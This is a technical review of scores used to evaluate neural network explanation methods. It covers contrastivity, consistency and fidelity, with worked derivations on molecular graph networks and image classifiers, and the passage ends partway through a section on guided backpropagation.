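# Evaluation metrics for neural network explanation methods and the assumptions they encode

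## How explanations of neural networks are scored

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training tunes on examples until most of the outputs are right. Reading the weights does not show why the network gave a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build explainers, which take a network and an input and return an account of the output. Different explainers can give conflicting accounts of the same output, so researchers also propose numerical scores for judging which explanations are good. Using such a score means accepting an assumption about how explanations should behave, and some of these assumptions conflict.

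### Logits, softmax and attribution maps

Take a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, and let its classes be cat, dog and rabbit. For each photograph it computes one raw score per class, the logit. Suppose a photograph of a cat on a sofa gets logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities $p$ that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

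Here the result is 66.5% cat, 24.5% dog and 9.0% rabbit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probability of "cat" can rise because the dog logit fell. Explaining the cat probability is therefore a different task from explaining the cat logit.

An attribution map assigns each input feature (a pixel, a word, an atom) a number for how much it counted towards an output. If a photograph is divided into four regions, a map for the cat logit might assign 1.2 to the ears, 0.9 to the face, 0.1 to the body and −0.2 to the sofa. A map for the dog logit might assign the same regions −0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. Contrastivity is how much the maps for different classes differ on the same input.

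Measuring how much each part of the input counted requires a point of comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of evidence, such as an all-black image. In the example above, the numbers in each map add up to the logit, which is consistent with a baseline whose logits are zero.

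Four explainers come up again and again in the literature:

- A gradient map records how fast the output would change if each feature changed slightly.
- Grad-CAM works on image networks built from convolutional layers, which scan the image for patterns. It weights each pattern detector in a late layer by the gradient of the class logit, adds up the detectors' responses, and keeps the positive part as a coarse heatmap.
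- LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. The linear model's coefficients are the map.
- SHAP estimates Shapley values, a device from game theory. It switches features one at a time from their baseline value to their real value and averages each feature's effect over all the orders in which the switching could happen.

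These methods can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where both features are 0 in the baseline and the input is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Shapley averaging gives each feature half the credit, because whichever feature switches second produces the whole rise. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from baseline to input. It gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along that line. They concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. The function is fully known, so better measurement would not resolve the disagreement.

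Some failures of explanation methods are less debatable. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns no importance to $x$, the only feature.

### Why there is no answer key

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its predictions with the correct labels. Explanations have no such labels, because writing them would require already knowing how the network reached its output.

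If the map for the cat photograph highlights the sofa, the network may be identifying cats by nearby furniture, so that the map is right and the network is flawed. Or the network may rely on the ears, and the explainer is wrong. A map that highlights the ears is no more trustworthy, since a faulty explainer can draw a sensible picture of a faulty network. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) lays out the combinations of a sound or flawed network with a sound or flawed explainer. A person who judges by whether the picture looks right reaches the correct conclusion only when both are sound.

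Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, while plausibility is how well it fits what people expect, whether or not the model works that way. Plausibility is easier to measure. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a hate-speech benchmark in which annotators highlight the words that justify their verdicts, and the score counts the overlap between those words and the explanation. A faithful explanation of a network that relies on a spurious cue will score badly on this test.

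According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. The most popular proxy is deletion. The tester ranks the features by the importance the map assigns them, removes the top-ranked ones from the input, and measures how far the network's score falls. A steep fall is taken as evidence that those features mattered to the network.

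Deletion has two known weaknesses. A photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the score may fall because the image is strange. And when two features carry the same information, removing one may leave the score unchanged even though the network uses it. Some researchers address the first problem by retraining a network on the altered images, but *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) points out that the test then no longer measures correctness with respect to the original network. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated errors caused by the artificial inputs, the model and the explanation method.

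Another approach is to test explanations on artificial data for which the correct answer is known. Researchers generate data in which, say, only the colour of a flower's petals determines its class, train a network on it, and check whether the map highlights the petals. This works if the network learned the intended rule. Researchers usually take high accuracy as evidence that it did, and Nauta and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy. But accuracy is weak evidence when another rule would have predicted the labels equally well, and Dembinsky and colleagues note that synthetic datasets sometimes allow more than one such rule.

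### Two catalogues of scores

In 2018, Honegger wrote in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* that there were metrics for comparing classifiers but none for comparing the quality of explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues later searched the literature up to January 2025 and found 362 publications that proposed an original score or a variant of one. They merged the scores into 41 groups and assigned each group to one or more of seven desiderata: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency.

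Fidelity is the most common target, with 18 groups aimed at it directly and three more in part. Plausibility follows with 12. Only two groups aim directly at consistency. One reruns the explainer on the same network and input, and the other varies the explainer's settings. The number of groups is a poor guide to how often researchers use each idea. The group with the most references (119) compares explanations with a reference answer built into a dataset. That answer comes from human annotation in 69 of them, which makes the comparison a test of plausibility, and from synthetic data in the other 50.

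Nauta and colleagues had earlier examined 312 papers from twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020, each of which introduced an explanation method. A third offered only anecdotal evidence (a few convincing examples), 58% used quantitative evaluation, and 22% reported a study with human subjects. Nauta and colleagues also proposed evaluating explanations on twelve properties, the "Co-12", which they grouped by content, presentation and user. The content properties are correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (how intelligible the features are). The presentation properties are compactness, composition and confidence. The user properties are context, coherence and controllability.

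The two schemes agree on much and part ways mainly over scores that compare explanations for different classes or from different models.

| What a high score rewards | Dembinsky and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate account of the model | Fidelity | Correctness, completeness |
| A fit with human expectations | Plausibility | Coherence |
| Similar maps for similar inputs | Continuity | Continuity |
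| Different maps for different classes | Plausibility | Contrastivity |
| The same map on a rerun | Consistency | Consistency |
| The same map for models with identical outputs | No group of its own | Consistency |
| Similar maps for different models trained on the same data | Plausibility, partly consistency | Consistency, if the models reason alike |

Dembinsky and colleagues place contrastivity under plausibility, arguing that people find it easier to follow explanations for "car" and "dog" when the two highlight different regions. Nauta and colleagues treat it as part of an explanation's content, following the argument that explaining an event means explaining why it happened instead of some alternative. A low score means that the explanation is harder to follow if the first placement is right, and that it lacks information it ought to contain if the second is.

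A contrastivity score measures how much the explanation maps for two classes differ, without checking either map against the network. A network may use the same pixels for both classes, as when one stroke decides between a 3 and an 8. A faithful explainer would then highlight the same place for both and receive a low score.

### What "consistency" can mean

The word covers at least four demands, and evidence that an explainer meets one of them does not carry over to the rest.

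The weakest requirement is repeatability, which means that an explainer run twice on the same network and input should return the same map. A plain gradient map passes trivially, but LIME can fail because it draws altered copies of the input at random. This requirement is uncontroversial because the network does not change between runs.

Implementation invariance compares two networks. Sundararajan and colleagues call networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however different their insides, and require that such networks receive identical attributions. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) writes the condition for two models $f$ and $g$, with $\phi_i(x; f)$ for the credit that feature $i$ receives at input $x$:

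$$f = g \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i(x; f) = \phi_i(x; g) \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } x$$

Implementation invariance requires that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. One argument for it is that attribution means dividing credit for an output among the inputs, a definition that does not refer to how the network computes the output. A network with more weights than it needs can also represent the same function in several ways, and its initialization may determine which one training reaches. Sundararajan and colleagues think it undesirable for explanations to change for that reason.

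Gradients satisfy the axiom because the chain rule gives the same derivative regardless of the intermediate steps used to compute it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate the axiom because they pass finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients, and the chain rule does not generally hold for finite differences. Grad-CAM can also violate it, because it depends on an internal layer that two equivalent networks may not share.

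The axiom applies to fewer cases than its name suggests, because it covers only networks that agree on all possible inputs, including static, nonsense and photographs that will never be taken. Two separately trained networks that agree on an entire test set will almost certainly differ on some other input, so the axiom does not apply to them. It also assumes that the reader wants to divide credit among the inputs. For a reader who wants to know how the network computes its answer, a difference in implementation is what needs explaining.

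Cross-seed consistency is agreement between the explanations of copies of one design trained from different random starts or data splits. Researchers have confused it with implementation invariance, which concerns models that compute the same function. Nauta and colleagues describe a study that evaluated "implementation invariance" by comparing feature importances across random initialisations, although retrained copies generally don't compute the same function. They also cite a more careful version, which holds that copies from different seeds should get the same explanation when they follow the same reasoning path. Checking whether they do requires knowing how the models reason, which is what explanations are meant to show.

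Cross-architecture consistency compares explanations from networks of different design trained on the same task. Dembinsky and colleagues found four publications that score explanations using other models, at least one of which directly measures how similar the explanation maps are. They do not require such agreement because they reject the assumption that different models should all follow the same reasoning.

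### Many models, one task

Their reason has a name. The statistician Leo Breiman, writing in 2001, coined the term "Rashomon effect" for cases in which many different models describe the same data about equally well, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crimes from entirely different perspectives. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the idea into a definition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the models under consideration, let $\hat{L}(f)$ be the average error of model $f$ on the training data, and let $\hat{f}$ be a model with the lowest such error. For a tolerance $\theta \geq 0$, the Rashomon set is

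$$\hat{R}_{set}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \leq \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

The Rashomon set contains every model in a family $\mathcal{F}$ whose error is within $\theta$ of the best. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives the example of $\theta = 0.01$, which means staying within 1% of the best accuracy, and *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes a drop of 1–3% as typical. The family can be narrow, such as networks with a fixed number of layers, or can mix several types of model. An earlier version of the definition, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), measures the tolerance from a chosen reference model instead of the best one. Under both definitions, membership depends only on error, so two members need not use the same features.

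Suppose, for example, that two features always take equal values in the data, as pointed ears and whiskers might in a poorly chosen set of cat photographs, and that the correct output equals that shared value. The models $f(x) = x_1$ and $g(x) = x_2$ then make no errors, so both belong to the Rashomon set at every tolerance. Their gradient maps, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, do not overlap, yet each describes its model exactly. An explainer that divides credit equally between features that occur together returns $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ for both models. It earns a perfect score for agreement even though its explanation is wrong for both.

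Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several incompatible accounts equally well. Here the evidence is predictive accuracy, which does not distinguish $f$ from $g$. An input with ears but no whiskers could distinguish them, because the two models would give different outputs.

If two retrained networks rely on the same features in the same way but an explainer gives them different maps, the explainer is wrong. An agreement score cannot distinguish this error from a real difference between the networks, because it is low in both cases. Contrastivity scores are ambiguous too, because matching maps for two classes may come from an explainer that ignores the class or from a network that uses the same evidence for both. Evaluators have to specify when two explanations should differ and when they should match before they can use either score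 to judge an explainer.

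## Contrastivity on molecular graphs: should different classes have different explanations?

In *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Pope, Kolouri and colleagues held that explanations for different classes should highlight different parts of the input. They measured this with a score called contrastivity and used it to rule out one of the explainers they tested. Their best and worst results were almost exactly 100% and 0%, and the formulas alone may account for both.

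### The networks and the datasets

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecular graph the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Pope and colleagues describe each atom by 75 numbers that cover its element, hybridisation and valence. A graph convolutional layer replaces an atom's numbers with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', multiplies the result by a matrix of trained weights and applies a nonlinear function. Their network has three such layers, with 128, 256 and 512 features per atom, so an atom's final features depend on atoms up to three bonds away. The network then averages each feature over all $N$ atoms and computes each class logit as a weighted sum of the averages:

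$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\, e_k, \qquad e_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} F_{k,n}$$

Here $F_{k,n}$ is feature $k$ of atom $n$ in the last layer, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that feature for class $c$.

Three of the five datasets contain molecules. BBBP labels molecules by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier (1,560 do, 470 do not), BACE by whether they inhibit the enzyme β-secretase (691 do, 821 do not), and the NR-ER task of TOX21 by whether they activate the estrogen receptor (793 do, 5,399 do not). The other two datasets contain scene graphs, in which nodes are objects in a photograph and edges are relationships between them. Pope and colleagues built both datasets from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs annotated by crowd workers, using keywords such as "farm" and "downtown". One has 7,129 scenes labelled country or urban, and the other has 16,261 labelled indoor or outdoor.

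The trained networks ranked a random positive test example above a random negative one 96–99% of the time on four of the datasets and 88% of the time on TOX21. Every task has two classes, which strongly affects the contrastivity score.

### Five explainers and three scores

The gradient map takes the derivative of the class logit with respect to an atom's input features $X_n$, sets the negative components to zero, and measures the length of what remains:

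$$L^c_{\text{grad}}[n] = \left\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial X_n}\right)\right\rVert$$

Grad-CAM adds up an atom's last-layer features first, weighted by their importance to the class, and applies ReLU to the total. In this architecture the importance of feature $k$ is just $w_k^c$, up to a constant factor:

$$L^c_{\text{CAM}}[n] = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k w_k^c\, F_{k,n}\right)$$

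A variant averages the Grad-CAM maps of all three layers. The remaining two explainers are excitation backpropagation (EB) and c-EB. EB starts with a probability of 1 at the class output and passes it back towards the input through positive weights only. c-EB is a version of EB meant to cancel evidence that is not specific to the class.

Each explainer produces one map per class. Pope and colleagues scale the two maps so that all their values together sum to one, and then binarise them, which means recording only whether each node is marked or not. With $\hat m_0$ and $\hat m_1$ for the binarised maps and $|V|$ for the number of nodes, the scores are

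$$\text{contrastivity} = \frac{d_H(\hat m_0, \hat m_1)}{|\hat m_0 \vee \hat m_1|}, \qquad \text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|\hat m_0 \vee \hat m_1|}{|V|}$$

The Hamming distance $d_H$ counts the nodes that appear in one map but not the other, and $\hat m_0 \vee \hat m_1$ is the set of nodes in at least one map. Fidelity is the drop in classification accuracy after removing every node with a value above 0.01.

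If the map for class 0 marks atoms {1, 2, 3} of a ten-atom molecule and the map for class 1 marks {3, 4}, four atoms appear in at least one map. Three of them (1, 2 and 4) appear in only one, so contrastivity is 3/4 = 75%. The other six atoms are unmarked, so sparsity is 6/10 = 60%.

Pope and colleagues give a real example in their supplementary material. For a drug-like molecule of 29 atoms, the two Grad-CAM maps mark 14 atoms in total, with no overlap, so contrastivity is 100% and sparsity is 52%. That sparsity is unusually high for Grad-CAM, which averages 6% on that dataset.

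### The results

The table gives the lowest and highest average that each explainer obtained across the five datasets.

| Explainer | Fidelity (drop in accuracy) | Contrastivity (%) | Sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.19–0.53 | 0.02–0.77 | 0.21–14.23 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.11–0.36 | 99.99–100.00 | 2.62–9.36 |
| Grad-CAM, average of layers | 0.17–0.38 | 29.22–59.93 | 0.00–0.63 |
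| EB | 0.06–0.38 | 29.68–68.35 | 30.12–64.31 |
| c-EB | 0.04–0.35 | 73.41–97.23 | 31.31–76.31 |

Pope and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size and c-EB for large ones, where a person cannot inspect every node. The gradient method has the highest fidelity on every dataset, tying on BACE with EB and the layer-averaged Grad-CAM. Pope and colleagues still reject it for class-specific explanations, calling contrastivity "a key requirement".

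The fidelity result should also be interpreted with caution. On the molecular datasets, the gradient maps leave only 0.2–0.3% of atoms unmarked. If the same cut-off applies to both scores, the fidelity test deletes nearly the whole molecule, so a drop in accuracy would be unsurprising. The explainers being compared also delete different amounts, which adds to the known weaknesses of deletion scores.

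### How the formulas can produce both extremes

The argument in this part is a derivation from the formulas, and confirming it would take the trained class weights. It begins with how the two weight vectors $w^0$ and $w^1$ change in training. The usual loss for a softmax classifier is $-\log p$ of the correct class. Its gradients with respect to the two vectors are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w^0} = (p_0 - t_0)\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w^1} = (p_1 - t_1)\,e$$

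where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. Both the probabilities and the targets sum to one, so $p_1 - t_1 = -(p_0 - t_0)$, and the second gradient is exactly the negative of the first. Whatever a training step adds to $w^0$, it subtracts from $w^1$. This also holds for Adam, the optimiser that Pope and colleagues used, because Adam rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient and opposite gradients have the same size.

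After training, $w^0 = a + d$ and $w^1 = a - d$. The shared part $a$ is left over from the random starting values, and $d$ contains everything training added. Once $d$ is much larger than $a$, the two vectors are nearly opposite.

A small example shows how this affects Grad-CAM. Suppose there are two features and the weights start at $w^0 = (0.1, 0)$ and $w^1 = (0, 0.1)$. Training adds $(1, -1)$ to $w^0$ and subtracts it from $w^1$, giving $(1.1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1.1)$. An atom with features $(2, 1)$ then gets 1.2 for class 0 and −0.9 for class 1, and an atom with features $(1, 3)$ gets −1.9 and 2.3. ReLU removes the negative values, so each of these atoms appears in exactly one map and contrastivity is 100%. Only an atom whose features nearly balance, such as $(1, 1)$, can appear in both.

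The gradient map for the same weights behaves differently. For simplicity, assume that these two features are also the inputs. For class 0 the gradient at every atom is proportional to $(1.1, -1)$, and ReLU leaves $(1.1, 0)$. For class 1 it is proportional to $(-1, 1.1)$, and ReLU leaves $(0, 1.1)$. Both have positive length, so both maps mark every atom and contrastivity is 0%. In the real networks, an atom is missing from at least one map only if all 75 components of its gradient have the same sign (or are zero). If the signs were independent coin flips, the chance of this would be $2^{-74}$. They are surely not independent, but a single component of each sign is enough to put the atom in both maps.

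The two explainers therefore score at opposite ends of the contrastivity scale from the same evidence. Grad-CAM sums over features before discarding negative values, while the gradient method discards negative values before combining features. Summing the gradient's components before applying ReLU would raise its contrastivity from near zero to near perfect. The argument doesn't depend on what the network learned, so a network fitted to shuffled labels should produce the same two extremes.

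The layer-averaged version of Grad-CAM offers a partial check. If the class weights are opposites, so are the gradients at every earlier layer, and each of the three layers assigns each atom to exactly one class. Averaging the layers marks an atom for a class if any layer did, so an atom is missing from one class's map only when all three layers agree. If the layers' assignments were independent and equally likely to favour either class, this would happen a quarter of the time. Contrastivity should therefore drop from 100% to 25%, or somewhat higher because neighbouring layers hold related features. Sparsity should be close to zero because every atom is marked in at least one map. The published figures are 29–60% for contrastivity and at most 0.63% for sparsity.

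The Grad-CAM maps still show something reasonable. When $w^0$ and $w^1$ are nearly opposite, the atoms marked for class 0 are the ones whose features favour class 0 over class 1. Pope and colleagues also counted which connected groups of nodes recur in the maps, and the results look sensible: shelves with toiletries for indoor scenes, blue sky with clouds for outdoor ones, and groups containing three halogen atoms for the blood-brain barrier. They say that the chemical groups still need experimental confirmation. These recurring groups are better evidence for Grad-CAM than its contrastivity, which would have been just as high without them.

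### What random maps score

A score of 81% or 97% sounds high, but how high depends on what two unrelated maps would get. Suppose each map marks every node independently with probability $p$. A node then appears in exactly one map with probability $2p(1-p)$ and in at least one with probability $p(2-p)$. On a large graph contrastivity is therefore close to

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{p(2-p)} = \frac{2(1-p)}{2-p}$$

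If an explainer marks each node at random with probability $p$, independently for each class, its expected contrastivity is 95% at $p = 0.1$, 67% at $p = 0.5$, and 18% at $p = 0.9$. An explainer can therefore get high contrastivity by marking a few nodes at random.

The published sparsity figures can be used to estimate this baseline for each explainer. If two independent maps each mark a share $p$ of the nodes, and a share $s$ is left unmarked by both, then $(1-p)^2 = s$, so $p = 1 - \sqrt{s}$. The estimates below are approximate because they use dataset averages.

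| Explainer and dataset | Nodes in at least one map | Two random maps would score | Published contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, BBBP | 94% | 40% | 99.99% |
| Gradient, BBBP | 99.8% | 9% | 0.45% |
| EB, BBBP | 60% | 78% | 51% |
| c-EB, BBBP | 59% | 78% | 97% |
| c-EB, indoor vs outdoor | 24% | 93% | 73% |

Grad-CAM is far above chance, as it should be if its two maps divide the molecule between them. Pope and colleagues rank c-EB second for contrastivity, and on molecules it also beats the random baseline. On indoor and outdoor scenes, however, its two maps surprisingly overlap more than random maps of the same size would, so its 73% score there reflects how few nodes it marks.

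### Changing the maps without changing the predictions

So far the maps have explained logits, as the formulas of Pope and colleagues require. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits contain something that never reaches the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this precise. Let $g$ be any function of the input, and add it to every logit:

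$$\tilde y^c(x) = y^c(x) + g(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \tilde p_c(x) = p_c(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde y^c(x) = \nabla y^c(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

Every probability stays the same, and so does the training loss. Every logit gradient changes by $\nabla g$, which can be anything.

In a network with logits $2x_1$ and $x_2$, the gradient map for class 0 marks feature 1 and the map for class 1 marks feature 2, so contrastivity is 100%. Adding $10x_3$ to both logits changes the maps to {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Two of the three marked features now appear in only one map, so contrastivity falls to 67%. Adding $10x_1 + 10x_2$ instead would make both maps {1, 2} and reduce contrastivity to 0%. All three networks give the same probabilities for every input.

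This complicates the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires identical maps for networks with identical outputs. If the output is the probability, the three networks are equivalent, and any explainer that gives them different maps breaks the axiom. If the output is the logit, the networks are not equivalent and their maps may differ. Gradient maps satisfy the axiom only if the output is taken to be the logit.

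In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) made such a change to a standard image network, which moved its Grad-CAM heatmaps into a corner of the picture without changing any probability.

How often ordinary training produces a large shift is a separate question. With two classes, the updates to the final weights cancel, so training does not build up a shared component. Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that logit gradients look so orderly when nothing in the loss constrains them. They hypothesize that the logits also encode, as a side effect, how typical an input is of each class. In their experiments on small photographs, strengthening this encoding made the gradient maps more structured and more explanatory. If they are right, a logit map partly shows what the class looks like and only partly how the network chooses between classes. For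 the same reason, they recommend that deletion tests measure changes in probability or accuracy instead of logits. The fidelity score of Pope and colleagues follows this recommendation by using accuracy, but the maps used to choose which nodes to delete still come from logits.

### When classes share their evidence

The contrastivity score assumes that different classes depend on different parts of the input. The two-class derivation shows how training can make this assumption look true whether or not it is. With more classes, the updates to the class vectors still sum to zero, but two similar classes can both gain weight on a feature while other classes lose weight on it, so the maps for those two classes can legitimately overlap.

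Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), show a photograph of a black-footed albatross for which a network gives 22% to albatross and 73% to northern fulmar, a similar seabird. Grad-CAM highlights the bird for both classes, which is correct because both logits depend on it. A contrastivity score would penalise Grad-CAM for highlighting the same region. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020), use a spoonbill and a flamingo. An ordinary Grad-CAM map for "spoonbill" highlights the bird's body shape and colour, although its neck best distinguishes it from a flamingo.

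Molecules can violate the assumption in another way. Suppose a network classifies a molecule as toxic if it contains a certain chemical group and non-toxic otherwise. When the group is missing, its absence is the whole reason for the prediction, and no atom in the graph represents that absence. A faithful map for "non-toxic" might well be empty. Contrastivity is then 100% if the map for "toxic" marks even one atom, and undefined (0/0) if that map is empty too. Designers of molecular tests have had to deal with this asymmetry. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) uses the B-XAIC benchmark to compare maps with the known substructure only for the positive examples.

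### "Why this class rather than that one?"

Defenders of contrastivity can reply that an explanation which fails to separate two classes does not answer the question people ask. Miller reviewed the philosophical and psychological literature in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and concluded that people explain why an event (the fact) happened instead of an expected alternative (the foil). "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean why she opened it instead of leaving it closed, why she opened the door instead of the window, or why Elizabeth opened it instead of Michael, and each question has a different answer. Miller also reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's 1990 argument that such questions are generally easier to answer than a plain "why", because the answer can leave out everything the fact and the foil have in common.

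Philosophers disagree about whether all explanation is contrastive. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes some who hold that every scientific explanation is, others who hold that none genuinely is, and a third view that the dispute is only about language. But the reply depends only on the weaker claim that users of a classifier often have a foil in mind, which is hard to deny.

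Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, give the example of a short biography that a network classifies as a dentist's. The words that explain "dentist rather than accountant" need not explain "dentist rather than surgeon", since a phrase such as "maxillofacial surgery" could fit both medical professions. Their method starts from the last layer, where each logit is the product of a class vector $w^c$ and the network's internal representation $h$ of the text. The network prefers the fact $y^*$ to the foil $y'$ exactly when

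$$(w^{y^*} - w^{y'})^{\top} h > 0$$

This choice depends only on the component of the representation $h$ along the difference of the two class vectors. Any component at right angles to that difference supports both classes equally, and Jacovi and colleagues remove it before looking for the responsible words or concepts.

Jacovi and colleagues applied the method to a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Such models are known to rely on word overlap, predicting "follows" when all the content words of the second sentence already appear in the first. They removed the overlap information and measured how much the model's preference for "follows" weakened. The effect was 0.433 against "neither" and 0.006 against "contradicts", on a scale from −1 to 1. A single map for "follows" would hide this difference.

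Explaining the difference between two logits also disposes of the softmax shift, since the added function cancels:

$$(y^0 + g) - (y^1 + g) = y^0 - y^1$$

In the earlier example the difference is $2x_1 - x_2$ before and after adding $10x_3$, and its gradient is $(2, -1, 0)$ in both cases. Feature 3, which never affected a probability, gets no credit. For more than two classes, Wang and Wang subtract a weighted average of the rival maps, with weights $\alpha_s$ that come from a softmax over the rival logits:

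$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\, \phi^s$$

The weights sum to one, so a shared shift cancels here too. They prove that for gradient methods this is equivalent to explaining the probability directly, which takes only one backward pass.

Wang and Wang blurred every pixel in the albatross photograph that ordinary Grad-CAM marked as counting against "albatross". The probability of albatross should have risen, but it fell from 22% to 1%. When they used the weighted version to choose the pixels, it rose to 84%. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment on 200 species of birds. They considered only the two most probable classes, of which the second had an average share of 29%. Blurring the pixels that counted against the second class raised its share to 46% with the logit map and to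 76% with the weighted map. They could not reproduce the look of the published heatmaps, and they found an error in one of the original equations, but their numbers followed the same pattern.

A drawback of contrastive maps is that they leave out evidence the network uses for both classes, such as the spoonbill's colour. Wang and Wang accept this and report that logit maps are better at locating the object, while probability maps are better at showing what separates the classes.

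The reply therefore supports contrastive explanations but does little for the contrastivity score. In a two-class task, the explanations of $y^0 - y^1$ and $y^1 - y^0$ contain the same numbers with opposite signs. If we keep only the positive part of each, the maps never overlap, so every explainer that gives each atom one signed number scores 100%. With absolute values, they all score 0%. Wang and Wang observed the same thing with many classes, where subtracting only the strongest rival makes the maps for the top two classes exact inverses. A better test, like those of Jacovi and of Wang and Wang, measures whether the highlighted features change the network's choice between fact and foil. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes such a test, called the "contrastive contrastivity score". It perturbs the regions highlighted by a "why B rather than A" map and uses the resulting differences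 in class probability, so despite its name it measures something different from the older score.

### Whether graph benchmarks still use the score

Researchers who evaluate explanations of graph networks have largely stopped using contrastivity. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) cites Pope and colleagues but ranks explainers by a combination of two fidelity measures, which test whether an explanation is sufficient for the prediction and whether it is necessary. A 2022 survey of graph explainers, listed in Dembinsky and colleagues' review, groups the available scores under fidelity, sparsity, stability and accuracy.

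Recent benchmarks continue in this direction. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, tabulate the criteria used in 19 earlier works on graph explanations, and contrastivity is not among them. Their own ten-score framework also omits contrastivity, although it builds on Nauta and colleagues' Co-12 list, which includes it. They also drop sparsity, arguing that it rewards brevity over faithfulness. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated about two million explanations for ten tasks and scored them on stability, compactness, running time and "pertinence".

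Contrastivity has no random baseline, and two random maps can reach 95% on it. Pertinence adds this baseline. It removes edges or replaces features in the explanation's order of importance, does the same in random orders, and counts how often the explanation's order lowers the network's output faster. An explanation no better than chance therefore cannot score well on pertinence.

The other two scores of Pope and colleagues, fidelity and sparsity, have lasted longer. *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (2025) still multiplies fidelity by a sparsity score of nearly the same form, computed for one class at a time. Contrastivity is still used in work on images. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses a standard measure of image similarity to compare the map for the predicted class with the map for another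 class drawn at random. Random draws rarely produce similar pairs such as albatross and fulmar, so shared evidence lowers the score less.

A more direct check now exists for molecules. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand so that each detects one specified chemical pattern, and validated them on millions of molecules. Because the decision rule is known, an unexpected map must be the explainer's error. They also built a network that reliably detects its pattern but causes integrated gradients to spread credit across the whole molecule.

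## Image explanations that ignore the class or the weights

A contrastivity score is hard to interpret when two classes share evidence, because their maps should overlap, but much easier when an explainer returns almost the same map for every class, even unrelated ones. Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups found that some popular image explainers do this and traced the cause to the explainers' formulas.

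### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

A gradient map of a photograph usually looks like noise. Guided backpropagation produces a much cleaner picture in which the object's outlines stand out. Both methods pass a signal back through the network from a class logit, and they differ only at the ReLU units. The ordinary gradient blocks the signal at every unit whose input was negative when the network processed the photograph. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal that arrives from the layer above.

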